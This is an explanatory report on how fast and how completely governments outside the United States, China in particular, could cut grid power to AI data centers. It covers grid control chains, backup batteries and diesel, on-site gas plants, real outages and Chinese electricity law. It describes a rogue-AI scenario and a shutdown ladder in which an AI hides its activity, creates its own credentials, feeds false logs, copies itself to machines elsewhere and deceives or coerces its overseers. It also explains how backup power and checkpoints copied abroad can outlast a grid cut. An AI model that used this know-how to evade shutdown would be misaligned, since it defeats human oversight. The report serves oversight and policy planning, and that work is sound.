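# How fast and how completely a state could cut power to AI data centers in China, Ireland and other countries outside the United States

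## The steps between a government order and a stopped data center

AI data centers hold the specialized chips on which companies train AI models and run them for users. These chips draw a great deal of electricity, most of it from public grids, and states own, license or regulate the companies that run those grids. A government that wanted to stop the computing in a particular building could therefore order its power cut. It might want to do so because an AI system had escaped its owner's control, or because the owner was breaking a ban on training more powerful models.

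In an appendix on emergencies in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that if AI systems run only in data centers, shutting them down is "relatively technically straightforward". They say this in passing, without a worked example or a particular grid in mind. They reserve drastic measures, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid, for an AI that has spread onto personal computers, and they are unsure that anything would work in that case.

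Most grid law was written to deal with cold snaps, dry reservoirs and unpaid bills, before cutting power to AI data centers became an issue. The evidence on what a state can do with its grid therefore comes largely from shortages, and applying it to AI data centers requires inference at nearly every step.

### Who controls the supply

Power plants feed a high-voltage transmission grid, which a transmission operator runs for a country or region. Staff in the operator's control room, called a dispatch center, balance supply and demand by instructing power plants, substations and large users. Substations lower the voltage and pass the power to a distribution operator, whose lines reach most customers. A small data center connects to these distribution lines, but a site that draws 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes, often has its own connection to the transmission grid.

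Behind the meter, the site operator controls the transformers, batteries and generators and decides whether to switch any of them off. In a colocation data center, the operator is a landlord that runs the power equipment and rents space to tenants, who run the computers.

An energy ministry usually holds whatever emergency powers the law grants, while the regulator licenses the grid companies and approves the rules under which they may refuse or cut off a customer. Neither operates the switches, so a minister's order has to go through a company before the power is cut. In some countries a single state utility owns the whole electricity supply chain, which leaves fewer steps between the order and the shutdown. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, a Cambridge study of 47 countries and territories, warn that hosting a facility or being home to the firm that owns it does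 not alone establish that a government controls it.

### Four ways to restrict power

People use "cutting the power" to describe very different measures. One is a *connection restriction*, which is a refusal of a data center's request to join the grid or a condition placed on it. Such a restriction can cap future AI compute, but it doesn't switch off data centers that are already connected. From 2022, Ireland's transmission operator, EirGrid, in effect stopped taking applications for new data centers around Dublin, while existing ones kept running as before.

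*Rationing* is an order to use less electricity, or to use it only at certain hours, for days or weeks. Chinese provinces rationed power to factories in the autumn of 2021. A data center can comply by slowing its machines, or it can technically comply without slowing them by replacing some grid power with power from its own diesel generators.

In *load shedding*, the grid operator deliberately cuts off some users to keep the rest of the system stable. South Africa's utility, Eskom, did this for years, rotating the cuts among areas for two to four hours at a time. The operator selects districts and feeders rather than singling out users for wrongdoing, usually spares priority users such as hospitals, and restores supply as soon as it can. A data center's generators can easily cover a four-hour outage.

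The only suitable way to cut a data center's power is *disconnection*, which means opening the switches that join one named site to the grid. Grid companies routinely disconnect customers who don't pay. States have also disconnected cryptocurrency mines, which, like AI data centers, use a lot of electricity. In January 2022, Kazakhstan's transmission operator cut supply to the mines during a winter shortage.

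### From the order to the last running machine

Authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down, according to Barnett and colleagues. Some governments lack this information. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that his officials did not know who was buying or importing Nvidia's AI chips. He had asked Washington for a list of buyers.

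Outsiders also find it hard to tell which data centers run AI. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) assembled an inventory of 9,946 data centers from public documents and looked for direct evidence of AI use at 451 candidate sites. They found enough at 181 and had to estimate AI use at the rest from physical signs such as power capacity, rack density and liquid cooling. A grid company would do better, because a site cannot hide a 100-megawatt load from the company that supplies it. But the company's billing records would show only a large, steady load, not what the chips were computing or for whom.

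Next, the government needs legal authority for the order. The law must allow someone to give it on grounds the law recognizes, and the owner may be able to ask a court to suspend it. This step varies more between countries than any other. It could take minutes under a broad emergency power, or months without one.

Relaying the order is routine by comparison, since dispatch centers instruct substations and large users every day. For an order like this, they would also check that it was genuine and how losing the load would affect the grid. Losing several hundred megawatts of demand at once raises the grid's frequency, so a careful dispatcher would disconnect large sites one after another. Opening the switches takes seconds where the control room can operate them remotely, and perhaps hours where a crew has to drive out.

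At that point the site's own equipment takes over, usually automatically. Backup power consists of batteries, which run the computers for some minutes, and generators, which run them for as long as the fuel lasts. Some sites also have on-site generation, a power plant at or beside the data center that supplies it continuously, so opening the grid switches may have no effect. According to Xie and colleagues, developers increasingly build such plants because new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, whereas gas turbines can be installed within weeks. To stop a site like that, the authorities would have to cut off its gas or send people in.

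The last step is keeping the site off. An operator who wants to resume can truck in diesel, rent mobile generators or press the grid company to reconnect. To prevent this, a government would need a standing order against reconnection and probably someone on the premises. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 paper, describes a strict version for an international agreement, in which states would, as a last resort, power off or physically disconnect their AI chips, and inspectors from rival states would confirm it.

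### Measuring a cut

Two quantities make it possible to compare one country with another. The first is the time to stop, which runs from a government's decision to the moment when the computing equipment has no power:

$$T_{\text{stop}} = t_{\text{authority}} + t_{\text{relay}} + t_{\text{switching}} + t_{\text{site power}}$$

The formula leaves out the time a government would need to find the data centers' addresses if it did not already have a list. The last term has no upper limit for a site with its own power plant and a secure fuel supply.

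The second is completeness, the share of the targeted computing load that is off at time $t$ after the order. With $L_0$ for the load before the order and $L(t)$ for the load still running,

$$C(t) = 1 - \frac{L(t)}{L_0}.$$

Suppose a government targets ten sites of 100 megawatts each, so $L_0$ is 1,000 megawatts. Eight have generators with fuel for 24 hours, and two run on their own gas plants. If the grid company opens the switches at the moment of the order, all ten sites are still computing as before an hour later, and completeness is 0 percent. After a day, the eight have burned their fuel, 200 megawatts are still running, and completeness is 1 − 200/1,000, or 80 percent. The grid company can do nothing more to raise it. If lawyers first spend three days arguing over the legal basis, completeness reaches 80 percent at the end of the fourth day.

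Cutting 80 percent would achieve most of a government's aim if it wanted to shrink the country's total AI capacity, but very little if it wanted to stop one AI system that can move between sites. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, while the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the two remaining sites in the example could power about 130,000 GPUs.

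Completeness also overstates a government's success if its list of data centers has gaps. $L_0$ excludes any unlisted data center, so a cut can score 100 percent while the system the government meant to stop keeps running in one.

### Why American officials could not do it quickly

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab issued on 28 October, examines the problem for the United States. It arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in six escalating steps, the last of which is cutting grid power.

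| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm deploying the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily cut network access and revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
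| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | One missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI reaches compute abroad |

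Colgan and colleagues put cutting grid power last because it is the least precise and most damaging response. It shuts down everything in the building, including the machines of uninvolved tenants. Officials would use it only if the developer had refused or been unable to act, if the AI had turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, or if people were still arguing over whether anyone had lost control. A capable AI could cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so Colgan and colleagues don't treat several happening at once as mere bad luck.

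In the paper's deliberately modest example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented colocation space. Over several weeks, the adapted model breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself and feeds the firm false logs. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted version, but someone knows or can find out which building it is running in.

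If the authorities wanted to cut the power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law", according to Colgan and colleagues. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, let alone because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order it, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. The white paper still treats the courts as the realistic route and the grid as a weak backstop, partly because on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events after they had lost their grid connection.

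New legislation has not yet addressed this gap. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision. The American "kill switch" bill that the German broadcaster DW covered in July 2026 would have the AI company disable or throttle its own systems, which is rung 3. Britain has since rejected a proposal for a shutdown power of its own.

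The finding has two limits that matter for other countries. First, it concerns a moderate danger, and the paper concedes that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. Second, it concerns US domestic law. A state with broad emergency powers and a government-owned grid might complete in an hour the step that blocks the US government.

The physical obstacles, such as those at rung 4, vary less between countries than the legal ones. An operator who cooperates can shut down the computers and keep the generators off, so the government doesn't need the grid company. An operator who refuses will keep the generators running, and if the operator simply can't be reached, they will start automatically. A grid cut therefore tends to be slowest when a government has to depend on it, whatever its law allows.

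The 2025 claim holds up better than the headline on the Brown paper suggests, because it was about what is technically possible, and most of the obstacles in the United States are legal. Barnett and colleagues also never said that the shutdown had to go through the grid. They rate controls inside the data center, such as kill switches for the chips, among the methods that face no technological hurdles. But the claim assumes that the AI stays in data centers whose locations are known, and it doesn't account for backup power, which matters when the cut is made from outside the building.

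### How much AI compute these grids carry

Other countries' grids matter for the last entry in the ladder, an AI that reaches compute abroad. The most recent estimate of the AI chips on those grids is in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic chip production to work out where the chips have gone since 2022, and published the shares on 27 October 2026. Xie and colleagues instead counted buildings and added up their power capacity. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, summarizes older data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a very different figure from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute.

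| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18%, by subtraction |
| Xie and colleagues, November 2026 | Power capacity of AI-oriented data centers in 2024 | 67% | – | 33%, China included |
| MUFG, February 2026 | Computing power, 2025–26 estimates | 75% | 15% | EU under 5%, others 5% |
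| CAICT, in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* | "Intelligent computing capacity" | 31% | 39% | 30%, by subtraction |

The first two rows use unrelated methods, and their estimates of the American share differ by five points, which is some reason to trust both. By these estimates, even if every grid outside the United States cut power to its AI data centers at once, and all of them stopped, about 70 percent of the world's AI compute would keep running. Xie and colleagues put AI data center power at 13.8 gigawatts worldwide in 2024, with 9.2 in the United States and 4.6 in all other countries combined.

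China's share is the hardest to estimate. The 15 percent resembles a figure that Epoch AI gave for May 2025, from a database of known GPU clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that the Chinese entries in such data include only verified systems and are a lower bound. Oddly, this lower bound is higher than the newer estimate, probably because a list of known clusters misses capacity everywhere, including in America. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one Nvidia chip, had been smuggled into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12 percent, close to the customs-based figure. CAICT's 39 percent must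 refer to a much wider class of machines, and a tenth or a little more is the better estimate for advanced AI chips.

Europe's share is small, according to rough estimates. MUFG puts the EU's share at under 5 percent. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged in June 2026 that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than one American complex that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic.

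That leaves about 13 percent for the Gulf, the rest of Asia, Britain, Canada and everywhere else. This figure comes from subtraction rather than measurement, and it may be too high. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the countries outside the United States, China and Europe will reach only about 11 percent by the end of the decade.

The people using AI chips may also be in a different country from the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that customers can use many of these machines remotely through cloud services. The Straits Times reports that the US government is preparing rules against data centers anywhere in the world that give Chinese firms such access to restricted chips. Cutting power in China would not affect the computing those firms rent abroad, and cutting power in Malaysia might stop work for a client in Shanghai. Ownership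 is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An order that all five obeyed would reach far more of that compute than power cuts in every country outside the United States.

These shares will soon be out of date. Global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and at that pace about 70 percent of the compute that will exist a year from now has not yet been installed. Much of it may be built on grids that supply little AI compute today. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India and 4 in South Korea. Announced projects are often scaled back before they are built, but the Emirati plan alone is larger than the 4.6 gigawatts that Xie and colleagues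 found outside the United States in 2024.

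## How long a data center runs after the grid is cut

After the grid company disconnects a data center, how long it keeps running depends on the equipment and fuel at the site. An ordinary commercial data center with diesel generators can usually run at full load for one or two days, or longer if fuel deliveries continue. Some AI training sites would stop much sooner, and a site with its own gas power plant might not stop at all.

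### From batteries to generators

When the grid voltage fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over at once, so the computers keep running. NERC's *Incident Review*, a 2025 report by the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the main designs. Many sites have central battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts each, while others put a 3 or 4 kilowatt unit in every rack. In both designs, the batteries only have to last until the backup generators start. Some sites instead use a spinning flywheel, whose momentum drives a generator until a diesel engine takes over.

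When the grid is cut, batteries typically power a data center for five to fifteen minutes, and diesel generators usually need between ten seconds and a minute to start and pick up the load. If the generators don't start, the site stops when the batteries run out. It may stop sooner if the cooling isn't on batteries too, because densely packed AI chips overheat quickly.

At some of the data centers that NERC examined, the control system moves the site to backup power after three dips in grid voltage within about a minute, and the site stays on backup until staff switch it back by hand. A deliberate cut would trigger the same equipment.

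### How much fuel sites store

The best-known standard comes from the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers in four tiers. At Tier III, staff can take any component out of service for maintenance without stopping the computers, and a Tier IV site also keeps running after any single failure. Designers must treat the generators as the site's own power source, so the generators have to meet these requirements while carrying the load (Uptime Institute, 2020).

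Power Magazine gives the Tier III minimum as 12 hours of fuel, and Flexential's *Data center tier comparison chart*, a data center company's sales sheet, lists 12 hours for Tier II as well. The fuel runs out long before the engines have to stop. Uptime's standard, as quoted in Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets in Tier III and Tier IV* (2013), requires generators at Tiers III and IV to have no limit on consecutive running hours. Cummins' *Data Center Continuous Ratings* adds that the manufacturer's certificate of unlimited running time is enough to comply.

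Engineers commonly cite 12 hours as the minimum fuel reserve for the top grade of China's national design code, GB 50174. The European EN 50600 series sorts sites into availability classes, mainly by how many independent supply paths they have. A government can't tell from a certificate under any of these standards how much diesel a site holds, because operators are free to store more than the minimum, and many do. Standby generators can typically run for 24 to 48 hours, according to BeBeez's trade-press report *Spain and Portugal hit by massive power outage* (2025).

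### What it takes to outlast the diesel

A liter of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy. A large generator turns a little under 40 percent of that into electricity, so it burns roughly 0.26 liters for each kilowatt-hour it supplies. With $V$ liters in the tanks, a burn rate of $r$ liters per kilowatt-hour, a load of $P$ kilowatts and deliveries of $D$ liters an hour, the fuel lasts

$$t_{\text{fuel}} = \frac{V}{rP - D}$$

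hours. If deliveries match consumption, the denominator is zero and the site can run indefinitely.

A site that draws 100 megawatts, cooling included, burns 26,000 liters of diesel an hour. The 12-hour minimum is 312,000 liters, and a 48-hour reserve is about 1.25 million. After that, the operator needs 624,000 liters a day, which is 18 tankers of 35,000 liters, or one every 80 minutes. An operator could probably arrange this for one site in a city that is otherwise functioning. A 1,000-megawatt campus would need a tanker every eight minutes, and few fuel suppliers could keep that up for long.

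A partial blockade is less effective than the government might expect. If nine fuel tankers a day still reach the 100-megawatt site, its 48-hour reserve lasts about four days.

The operator can also make the fuel last longer by switching off most of the machines. At 1 megawatt, enough for about 650 GPUs, the same 1.25 million liters would in theory last 200 days. Generators burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour at light load, so the actual time would be shorter, but still months. Stopping fuel deliveries is therefore a reasonable way to end a large training run, but a poor way to stop a finished model that needs only a few chips.

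A state that wants the computers off needs a second order alongside the grid cut. It can forbid fuel deliveries, which doesn't require the operator's cooperation, but the site can keep running on the fuel already in its tanks. Or it can order the operator to keep the generators off, so that the computers stop within minutes, when the batteries run down. If the operator refuses, officials have to enter the site to enforce the order.

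Existing emergency orders rely on backup generators to keep data centers running, so they are no model for a shutdown. The US Energy Department told data centers to use their generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, according to The National, it let a grid operator move data centers to backup power if necessary. Both orders were meant to free electricity for other users.

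### How data centers fared in real outages

The best-documented case began in Britain late on 20 March 2025, when a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. The whole substation was off 28 minutes later. The outage cut power to 71,655 customers, and Heathrow Airport closed. NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), the official inquiry by Britain's electricity system operator, found three large data centers among those customers, belonging to Ark, Virtus and CyrusOne. All three kept running on their own generators.

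The local distribution operator then asked the three data centers to stay off the grid, or to draw no more than 1 megawatt each, until it had a transformer back in service. They stayed on generators until they were satisfied that the grid could meet their full demand. Engineers restored the 66-kilovolt part of the substation by 12:24 the next day, so the generators probably ran for about half a day. That is close to the 12-hour minimum, and NESO doesn't report that any data center ran short of fuel.

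The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 affected many more sites. Spain had 156 data centers operating at the time and Portugal had 41, by BeBeez's count. The blackout began at 12:33 and lasted about ten hours in most of the peninsula, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. *What happens to the internet when the power goes out*, from the German research center emergenCITY, puts the whole outage at about 23 hours.

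Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, told the trade press that its sites in Spain and Portugal ran throughout the blackout, as BeBeez also reported. This is the company's own account, but independent measurements are consistent with it. Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic through four of the region's internet exchanges fell only to the level of a normal night, although millions of people had no connection. Most research centers protected their data and equipment with batteries and diesel generators, according to Chemistry World's *Research centres weather unprecedented blackout in Spain and Portugal*.

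Some backup systems failed. In *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, Beck Peccoz (2025) told a meeting of network engineers that small data centers went down over the course of the outage because tanker trucks couldn't refill. Filling stations had no electricity, and traffic jams blocked the roads. emergenCITY also describes a fault in one fallback system that disturbed global internet traffic more than the blackout itself did.

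Beck Peccoz's account suggests that data centers would survive a targeted cut more easily than a regional blackout. If a government disconnects one site and leaves the surrounding city with power, fuel depots, pumps and traffic lights keep working, and the operator can get diesel as usual. Blacking out the whole district would make refueling harder, but it would also cut power to everyone who lives there.

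Colgan and colleagues don't name their two American events in their summary, but northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, has had four that fit their description. In three of the four, a fault on a high-voltage line led dozens of sites to disconnect from the grid almost simultaneously. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, counted the sites in the first two, and PJM, the region's transmission operator, published the loads. Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a presentation of preliminary findings, has figures for the largest event. The count for July 2024 is uncertain because Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* gives a lower one.

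| Date | Sites | Load that moved to backup | Return to the grid | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | 60 or about 70 | about 1,500 MW | about 1,260 MW stayed off for hours | NERC; Blunt and Hiller; Data Center Dynamics |
| 17 February 2025 | about 40 | about 1,500 MW | – | Blunt and Hiller; PJM |
| 22 July 2026 | – | about 3,800 MW | within 30 minutes | Wharton |

Most of the load that left the grid in July 2026 did so within about a minute. The total was not far below the 4.6 gigawatts that Xie and colleagues estimated for all AI data centers outside the United States in 2024.

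These three events are good evidence that the switch to backup works on a large scale, but weak evidence of how long sites can run on it. No one had cut the sites off from the grid. In the 2024 case, NERC found that the data centers' own protective equipment had disconnected them, while grid power was available again within a fraction of a second of each fault. The fourth Virginia event is a better test of endurance. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centers it served used backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's blog post *Data Centers and Outages*, which cites the state's environment agency. That is longer than the usual 24 to 48 hours, so at least some of the sites had probably refueled.

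The Virginia figures also suggest that a dispatch center on a large grid could disconnect several large campuses at once. In July 2026, PJM lost 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 percent of its total load, without warning. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.09 hertz, and operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. On a small grid, 3,800 megawatts would be a far greater share of the load, so a dispatcher would have to disconnect sites more slowly.

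### AI training sites may have less backup

The owner of a data center used for AI training has a reason to save money on backup generators, which are a large expense for a site of several hundred megawatts. No users are waiting for answers from a training run, and the owner can restart it after an interruption. Customers of a cloud data center expect it never to stop, because it runs services such as websites, payment systems and hospital records.

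Before AI data centers, scientific supercomputer centers had to choose which equipment to protect from power outages. According to Uptime Institute's *HPC supercomputing and traditional enterprise IT facilities operate very differently*, storage systems and network switches usually have redundant power because they are critical to the cluster. If a center protects only those parts, an outage would stop the main processors but leave the stored data intact.

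Microsoft announced in November 2025 that its new AI site near Atlanta did without on-site generation and UPS systems for its GPUs because the grid supply there was reliable enough. If the grid company disconnected a site like that, the GPUs would stop almost immediately, and the state would not need a second order about generators or fuel.

Other evidence suggests that Microsoft's design is not yet the norm. Malik's August 2026 article, *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, drew on interviews with more than three dozen power experts in the United States and Europe. They described batteries, generators and cooling systems at AI data centers malfunctioning or wearing out far sooner than expected, which implies that many of these sites have such equipment. The damage occurs because hundreds of thousands of GPUs start and pause in unison during training,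 and a site's demand can jump for a split second to 50 percent above its design capacity.

Diesel generators handle the large swings in power demand from AI training poorly. An operator who has lost the grid may well pause the training run and use the generators for storage, cooling and the machines that serve paying users. If so, a grid cut would stop most computing at some AI sites early on, even where the generators could in theory carry the full load.

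This evidence is too limited to estimate what share of AI training sites has full backup, and it comes mostly from the United States. A government can ask the operators of sites on its own territory what backup they have, or check the sites' environmental permits, which in many countries list every large diesel generator.

### Why on-site generation defeats a grid cut

Diesel generators run on tanks that have to be refilled by road, while a pipeline continuously supplies a gas plant at the site. For the gas plant, $D$ in the fuel formula always equals consumption, so $t_{\text{fuel}}$ has no limit. Cutting off the gas takes a separate order to the gas network company, which usually has a different regulator and follows different emergency rules from the electricity grid operator.

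American developers are building very large on-site power plants for data centers. One campus in Utah will have 4 gigawatts of gas generators, more than the city of Austin's entire demand, according to New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026). Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. Outside the United States, Ireland now requires new data centers to provide their own generation or storage, and China lets some data centers take power directly from wind and solar farms.

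Whether a utility can cut the power from a dedicated plant depends on who owns the plant and how it is connected. New Labor Forum also describes three gas-fired plants that the utility Entergy is building to power a single Meta data center in Louisiana. If the power reaches the site over Entergy's lines, Entergy can still cut it off. At the Utah campus, the utility may have no effective way to do so.

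Even a data center with its own power plant could lose power when the grid is cut. Many on-site plants run in parallel with the grid, which absorbs sudden changes in load. After a disconnection, the plant would have to absorb them alone. Malik reports that gas turbines developed cracks at Colossus, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, and that the operator installed batteries to smooth out the swings in load. A plant without enough batteries might trip when the grid is disconnected, but staff could restart it, so the data center would be down for a few hours at most.

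### What a training run loses

While a model is training, its current state is held in the GPUs' memory, which is erased when the power fails. The training software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters and the other data needed to resume, to permanent storage. If the power fails, the run loses the work since the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, that is 30 minutes of work on average and an hour at most. Even a few minutes of battery power may be enough to save a final checkpoint, in which case the run loses almost nothing.

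Developers are used to such losses because large clusters often break down. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, mostly from faulty hardware, and still spent more than 90 percent of that time on useful training. After a power cut, as after other interruptions, the run resumes from the last checkpoint once the power returns.

A training run that loses power can also resume at another site from a saved checkpoint. For a model with a trillion parameters, the checkpoint takes up about 14 terabytes if the software stores 14 bytes per parameter, as is common. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could copy that to another country in about 20 minutes. A site with 24 hours of diesel has ample time to do this after the grid is cut, and many developers keep copies in several places anyway. Finding the 10,000 or more GPUs needed to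 continue training is harder. A developer with a second cluster of that size could resume the same day, but one without might wait months.

A checkpoint is a working model even if training isn't finished, and cutting the power doesn't delete it. A government that wants to keep a model from running elsewhere would have to cut the site's network connections before or at the same time as its power, secure the storage, and find any copies moved off-site before the order.

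## China: who can order a cut and how the order reaches a data center

China has more AI compute than any other country outside the United States. Three state-owned companies run the grids that supply nearly all of it, so an order to cut the power would not have to go through a private utility. But under the published rules, provincial governments decide most restrictions on electricity use, and a shortage is almost the only reason they may impose them.

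### Three companies and eight hubs

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, also sets what grid companies may charge. It addressed its new transmission prices (NDRC, 2023) to State Grid, China Southern Power Grid and Inner Mongolia Power. The central government owns all of State Grid and about half of China Southern. Guangdong and Hainan provinces and a state insurer own the rest of China Southern, and Inner Mongolia's regional government owns Inner Mongolia Power.

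All three companies serve hubs of "East Data, West Computing", a program that the Chinese government launched in 2022 to steer data centers toward inland regions with cheap land and plentiful power. Three of its eight hubs are in the east, close to most users.

| Company | Territory | Hubs it serves |
|---|---|---|
| State Grid | Most of the country | Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, Yangtze River Delta, Chengdu-Chongqing, Gansu, Ningxia |
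| China Southern Power Grid | Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou, Hainan | Greater Bay Area (in Guangdong), Guizhou |
| Inner Mongolia Power | Western Inner Mongolia | Inner Mongolia, near Hohhot |

State Grid could therefore reach five of the eight hubs. At the Inner Mongolia hub, the central government would have to work through a company it doesn't own.

Some places also have smaller suppliers. The Yunnan Energy Bureau's *2024年云南省电力需求响应方案* (2024), a plan for paying customers to use less power at peak times, covers local supply companies and the operators of new distribution networks as well as China Southern's Yunnan subsidiary. A data center in an industrial park might buy its power from one of these smaller suppliers, but the law allows only one supplier in each supply area, so the authorities would know which company to instruct.

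### From Beijing down to the substation

Power dispatch in China has five levels: national, regional, provincial, prefecture and county (Regulatory Assistance Project, *Integrating Renewables Into Power Systems in China*, 2014). The higher centers manage long-distance lines and the largest power plants, and the lower ones manage the lines that feed towns and factories.

If the State Council, China's cabinet, wanted to disconnect a 100-megawatt data center in Gansu, State Grid's national dispatch center would instruct its northwest regional center, which would instruct the Gansu provincial center. The provincial center would probably pass the order to the prefecture's center, whose dispatchers deal with large local customers every day. The county center would be involved only if the site were small and on local lines. In an emergency, the national center could presumably telephone the prefecture's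 center directly.

In the south, the order would start at China Southern's own dispatch center and then go to the provincial center in Guangdong or Guizhou.

A large data center is fairly easy to separate from its neighbors on the grid. The national rules on supplying customers, *供电营业规则*, require anyone who takes power at 110 kilovolts or more to build the receiving equipment as a terminal substation, which is at the end of its line. The dispatcher can therefore disconnect that line without blacking out a district. The best-protected data centers have two independent supplies, so the dispatcher would have to disconnect both.

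A dispatch center has a chain of command inside its company and a government department supervising it from outside. Its dispatchers don't set the policy on whom to cut off. The National Energy Administration, which the NDRC manages, oversees dispatch nationally, and provincial energy administrations oversee it in their own regions, according to *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun (Gao, Wang and Li, 2026).

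China's 1993 Regulations on Grid Dispatch tie electricity use to a plan. According to the summary in UNEP's *Regulation on the Administration of Power Grid Scheduling*, nobody may use more electricity than the plan allows, and only the department that issued the plan may approve a change to it. Officials must set a quota before a user can break the rules by exceeding it.

Article 21 of the Electricity Law also provides that "No units or individuals may illegally intervene in the dispatching of power networks," in the translation on the Asia Pacific Energy Portal. A mayor would therefore need some legal authority to order a dispatcher to cut power to a data center. An instruction from the State Council would almost certainly meet that requirement.

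### What the Electricity Law permits

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress passed the Electricity Law (*中华人民共和国电力法*) in 1995 and amended it for the third time in 2018. The law requires a supply company to serve its customers without interruption as long as generation and supply are working normally. Article 29 allows interruptions for maintenance, lawful rationing, a customer's illegal use of electricity "and other reasons", but the company must notify the customer beforehand, as other regulations prescribe.

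Those "other reasons" leave some room for an order about AI, more than the ground of illegal use does. Article 32 forbids customers to endanger the power supply or disrupt the orderly use of power. Under Article 65, the electricity department first tells an offender to stop. If the offense is serious or the customer refuses, the authorities may suspend supply and impose a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. These articles deal with damage to the grid and to other customers, so they may not cover a data center that draws power normally while its AI breaks into hospitals abroad.

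The ordinary procedure for cutting off a customer has long required a written notice three to seven days ahead and a reminder half an hour before the power is cut. The written notice would give a developer ample time to copy a model to another site.

Customers have little recourse against a cut. They can complain to the electricity department, which is part of the government that may have ordered the cut, and they can claim damages from a power company that gave no notice, but neither remedy keeps the power on.

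### Orderly power use

The official name for power rationing is "orderly power use" (有序用电). The NDRC's load-management measures, *电力负荷管理办法（2023 年版）* (2023), set the rules for it. They took effect on 1 October 2023 and are valid for five years.

Orderly power use is meant to be the last resort. Grid companies first try demand response, in which customers volunteer to use less power in return for payment. A companion set of rules from the same year, the demand-side management measures, required each province to build up enough demand response by 2025 to cover 3 to 5 percent of its peak load, according to SMM (2023), a metals-market news service. Under a draft from the Shaanxi province Development and Reform Commission, *陕西省电力负荷管理实施细则*, heavy industry would move its consumption away from peak hours and buildings would turn down their air conditioning before officials start rationing.

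If a shortage remains, officials use a rationing plan prepared in advance. Each year the provincial power department and the provincial grid company draft the plan, the provincial government approves it, and city and county officials list the users and how much power each must give up. The plan must cover at least 30 percent of the area's highest recorded load, in six steps of 5 percent. Officials revise it before every summer and winter, and the listed users rehearse it.

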